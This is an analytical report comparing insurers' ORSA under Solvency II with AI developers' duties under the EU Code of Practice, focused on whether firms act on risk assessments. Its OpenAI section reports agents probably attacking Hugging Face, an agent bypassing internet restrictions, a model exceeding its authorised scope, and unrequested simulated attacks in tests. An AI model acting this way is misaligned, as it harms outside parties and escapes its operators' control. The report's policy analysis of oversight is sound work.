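Both regimes require firms to act on their assessments. An insurer has to consider its ORSA when it makes strategic decisions, and a developer that signs the Code can go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. There isn't much evidence on how far firms do so. Insurers seem to use the ORSA more than they did in 2016, though mainly for decisions about dividends, growth and capital. OpenAI restricted one model and shelved another in 2026 because of safety concerns, but outsiders don't know whether the Code played any part.

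### A duty to consider and a duty to stop

Article 45(4) of the Solvency II Directive makes the ORSA part of the insurer's business strategy and requires the insurer to take it into account in strategic decisions. Under Guideline 13 in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017 on Guidelines on own risk* (2015), the insurer should use both the final results and the insights gained during the work in at least capital management, business planning, and product development and design. For example, if staff discover halfway through an ORSA that a product is priced too low for its risk, the insurer should use that finding when it redesigns the product.

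The property insurer from the earlier examples has own funds of €160 million and an SCR of €100 million. Suppose its board wants to pay a dividend of €20 million. The solvency ratio today would still be 140%, above the board's limit of 130%. But the insurer projects own funds of €175 million and an SCR of €130 million in year 3. The dividend would reduce those own funds to €155 million and the ratio to 119%. The largest dividend that keeps the insurer within its limit for all three years is €6 million.

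After reading this ORSA, the board could cut the dividend, slow the insurer's growth or knowingly accept a lower ratio. It can choose the last option because the law requires a ratio of only 100%, and the board must consider the ORSA's results but doesn't have to follow them.

Measure 4.2 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, is stricter. A developer that doesn't find a model's risks acceptable must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The measure makes no exception when the model is profitable or a competitor is about to release a similar one. However, the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so a lax Framework can make the measure easy to satisfy.

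The AI Office also sees a biased selection of decisions, because a model that fails its assessment and never reaches the market doesn't need a Model Report. A lack of unfavourable first reports therefore doesn't show that developers ignore their tests. Insurers have to report every ORSA, whatever the results, so their supervisors have a better chance of seeing how a board responds to bad ones.

### The first year of the ORSA

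EIOPA (2017) collected observations from 31 national supervisors up to the end of 2016, the first year of Solvency II. Most insurers had a working ORSA process, but most boards' strategic decisions did not reflect the results. EIOPA concluded that this fell short of the legal requirements. Directors also seemed to leave crucial parts of the assessment unchallenged, and some ORSA reports did not compare the insurer's risks with the assumptions behind the SCR at all.

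Some insurers may have had little encouragement to improve. Of 31 supervisors, 23 had given insurers individual feedback on their ORSAs by the end of 2016, 20 had given public feedback, and 18 had done both. Six had given no feedback of either kind.

These findings are a poor baseline for measuring later progress. EIOPA didn't say how many insurers the supervisors had examined or how they judged whether a decision reflected an ORSA. Many boards had also been through only one yearly cycle under the new rules. EIOPA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2018), a set of slides presented to Irish actuaries, repeated the findings and urged insurers to turn results promptly into actions, but included no new data on whether they had.

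### Later evidence from insurers

EIOPA's *Public Statement on the Monitoring Exercise on the Use of Climate Change* (2025), a later EU-wide review, covers only climate risk. Supervisors studied insurers that held about 85% of the market but made up 26% of the companies. The average insurer in the sample was therefore about 16 times as large as the average insurer outside it, so the results mostly describe big firms.

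Most insurers in the sample now included climate scenarios in their ORSA, unlike in 2021. A growing number linked the results to specific management actions, and climate findings increasingly informed strategic decisions. But EIOPA found that this was still limited in parts of the market, partly because climate scenarios extend far beyond the usual business plan.

Insurers in countries with comparable exposures also disagreed about whether climate risk was material, and EIOPA doubted that differences in their risks fully explained the disagreement. An insurer that judges the risk immaterial doesn't have to run the scenarios, so its ORSA may have no effect on its climate strategy.

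Milliman's *2024 ORSA barometer survey for insurers in Ireland* (2024) asked more directly about decisions. Over 100 people responded, most of whom worked for insurers. Nearly 90% gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to the statement that the board and senior managers understood the ORSA's output well. Respondents most often said their company had recently used the ORSA for decisions on dividends, growth and capital management. Fewer mentioned reinsurance or investment choices.

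Milliman didn't ask how the ORSA had affected these decisions. It concluded from respondents' comments that insurers used the ORSA to understand the risks of a decision, but that it was "not necessarily a driver of strategic change". Senior executives and independent directors were the most confident that boards understood the output, but they also ranked the ORSA's use in strategic decisions as the area most in need of improvement. They are better placed than most to know whether an ORSA has changed a board's decision. However, Milliman counted people rather than companies, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells ORSA reviews.

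The order of work within the company may explain part of the problem. Milliman (2024) wrote that in the first years of Solvency II, insurers generally took the business plan as given when carrying out the ORSA. The property insurer could then learn from the assessment how much capital its growth plan needed, but the assessment could not lead it to grow more slowly. According to Milliman, it has since become good practice to use the ORSA to challenge the plan.

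Evidence from outside the EU is a reason to be sceptical of what insurers report about themselves. The Isle of Man Financial Services Authority's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Thematic Report and Feedback* (2024) draws on 93 questionnaire responses from non-life insurers and a closer examination of ten of those firms. All 93 said their board had steered the assessment and challenged its results, but 48% hadn't considered whether they needed capital beyond the legal requirement, and 29% hadn't carried out a reverse stress test. None of the insurers that had to compare their risks with the assumptions behind the legal requirement found a material difference.

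Some of these insurers may be so simple that the standard assumptions suit them. But it is hard to believe that every board seriously challenged its ORSA when almost half of the assessments didn't consider extra capital. The Isle of Man FSA published no figures on how often insurers used the results in decisions.

### Misconduct at American insurers

The strongest evidence that an ORSA changes behaviour comes from the United States. *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?* (Hills, Hribar and Krupa, 2025) found that listed insurers broke state insurance rules more often after they were required to carry out ORSAs.

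The American ORSA has similar aims to the European one. The guidance manual of the body that coordinates American state insurance regulators (NAIC, 2025) describes a process that should support decisions about risk and capital. An insurer that belongs to a group sends a confidential summary each year to the regulator of its lead state. States introduced the requirement at different times between 2013 and 2017 and exempted insurers below a $500 million threshold. This allowed Hills and colleagues to compare insurers that had just come under the rules with others whose position hadn't changed.

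Suppose, for example, that the share of insurers with a violation rises from 20% to 28% among those that become subject to the ORSA, and from 20% to 21.5% among the others over the same period. The estimated effect of the ORSA is the difference between the two increases, 8 minus 1.5, or 6.5 percentage points. The paper's actual estimate was also 6.5 points. The effect appeared about two years after the ORSA began and lasted for more than five years.

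The violations concerned how insurers handled claims and sold policies, where breaking a rule can save money. Insurers that had broken such rules before became 10.7 percentage points more likely to commit a violation, while the paper found no effect among those with a clean record. Its explanation is that managers had been wary of misconduct because they didn't know what it would cost them, and that some decided it was worth the cost once the ORSA had made them estimate it.

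Another possible explanation is that the ORSA helped regulators find more violations. Hills and colleagues tested this by looking at where the violations occurred. The increase appeared in states that didn't receive the ORSA summary, while the effect in the lead state was not statistically significant. This counts against the explanation, although insurers may also have behaved better where a regulator was reading their report.

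The study is still a working paper, and it counts only the violations that regulators found. The American rules also required insurers to set up a formal risk management programme, so the effect may come more from the programme than from the report. Even so, the study is better evidence of how firms behave than a survey in which managers describe their own conduct.

AI developers could make the same calculation if they used their assessments to estimate what a breach of the rules would cost them. The Code's risk assessment is less useful for that purpose because it covers harm to the public rather than to the company. A developer's legal department could still estimate that cost separately.

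### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made several costly decisions about its most capable models in the summer of 2026. The table uses dates from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Axios and Reuters.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it had found or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity |
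| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in training models for release by reinforcement learning, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July |
| 1 September | Limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers | Astra had reached the Critical level |
| 28 September (date of the press report) | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

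OpenAI's Preparedness Framework very probably influenced the decisions about GPT-6 Astra. The April 2025 version requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra as soon as it thought the model might be Critical. But the Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks earlier, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company would have done without the framework.

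The classification changed how OpenAI released Astra but didn't stop the release. The rollout began on 3 September, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. This may be what a good framework should achieve, since most customers can use the model without its most dangerous abilities. It also means a lot depends on the safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model carried out a simulated attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The Institute reported this on 28 September, but that date doesn't show whether OpenAI knew the result before it released Astra.

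GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety test that preceded an expensive decision. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly but dropped the plan after its own tests. The company was also under unusual pressure at the time. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI had then paused much of the work on its most capable models.

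A model that exceeds its authorised scope raises the risk of loss of control, one of the four risks the Code specifies. If OpenAI found that risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 obliged it to hold the model back. But OpenAI could have made the same decision under its own framework, or because it feared another scandal. Because OpenAI didn't release the model, the AI Office may have no document explaining one of the year's most important safety decisions.

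### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic changed its rules before they could force an expensive pause. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

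The case for the change is respectable. If one developer pauses and its competitors don't, a less careful company may release the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. A promise that the company would probably break under pressure is also worth little, and the new policy introduced the Risk Reports, which give outsiders more to examine. But a safety rule is most valuable when it is hard to follow, and the new version loosens the requirement in just those circumstances. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

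Insurers face the same competitive pressure, but the SCR limits how far they can give in to it, because every insurer must hold at least the required capital whatever its competitors do. A minimum requirement for all developers would address Anthropic's argument better than a unilateral promise could.

The change could put Anthropic's policy in conflict with the Code, which the company has signed. If Anthropic found a model's risks unacceptable while a competitor was close behind, its own policy might let it continue, but Measure 4.2 would not. Anthropic could try to avoid this by arguing that a risk is acceptable if competitors' models already create it. The AI Office should be wary of that argument, because every developer could make it about every other developer. Anthropic's Framework for the AI Office can differ from its published policy, so it may already deal with the problem.

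### Do developers follow their own rules?

Published studies mostly check what developers disclose. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting models from theft. A company may have good reasons not to publish its security measures, so a zero shows only that outsiders can't verify that it kept its promise.

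It is easier to check whether a report appeared on time. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, 16 business days later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July that year and published its model card on 20 August, 30 business days later. The model cards were public documents rather than Model Reports, and both models came out before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, so neither company missed a deadline under the Code. If the Code's deadlines had applied and the Model Reports had taken as long as the model cards, both companies would have missed even the extended deadline of 15 business days.

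It is harder to establish whether a company followed the substance of its framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied the accusation, calling the wording ambiguous and saying it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

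OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but a company that interprets its own rule after a release can nearly always find that it complied. The Code requires a yearly Framework assessment, which must include a plan to prevent further breaches if there is still a risk of them. These assessments would be a better check if the AI Office received all of them.

### The paperwork charge

Insurance executives often treat the ORSA as a chore. A columnist for Carrier Management (2026), an American trade magazine, had spoken to senior insurance executives who focused on strict compliance and felt overwhelmed by the work of writing the report. Williams (2026), a consultant to property and casualty insurers, acknowledged in the same magazine that many people see the ORSA as a box-ticking exercise, but argued that good scenario analysis can reveal risks before they materialise. These are anecdotes,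 but some respondents to Milliman's survey also complained that reports grew longer every year and that regulators' demands left less room for the insurer's own view.

A similar criticism applies to AI developers. If a company announces a launch date before its testers have finished, the tests are like an ORSA that takes the business plan as given. The testers can still recommend another filter or a warning in the report, but they will find it hard to recommend a three-month delay.

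The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests can overcome this pressure, but not how often they do. Suppose in one year assessments lead developers to add safeguards to ten models before anyone outside has heard of them, and to cancel one launch that the press finds out about. Outsiders would count one success instead of 11. They would also miss every case in which managers read a worrying result and went ahead anyway. The same is true of insurers. If a board privately cuts a planned dividend from €20 million to €6 million, outsiders see only the final amount.

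Supervisors can see more than the public, and they could collect better evidence without publishing confidential reports. An insurance supervisor could compare an insurer's business plan from before the ORSA with the one the board finally approved. The AI Office could ask each developer what launch date, safeguards and access rules it had planned before testing, and what it changed afterwards. The Code mentions anonymous staff surveys and internal reporting channels as signs of a healthy risk culture, and supervisors could use these to learn whether the people who run the tests think anyone acts on the results.

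Both authorities could then publish totals. If developers submitted 40 Model Reports in a year and the assessments behind them hadn't changed any launch date, safeguard or access rule, it would be hard to rebut the criticism that the reports are just paperwork.
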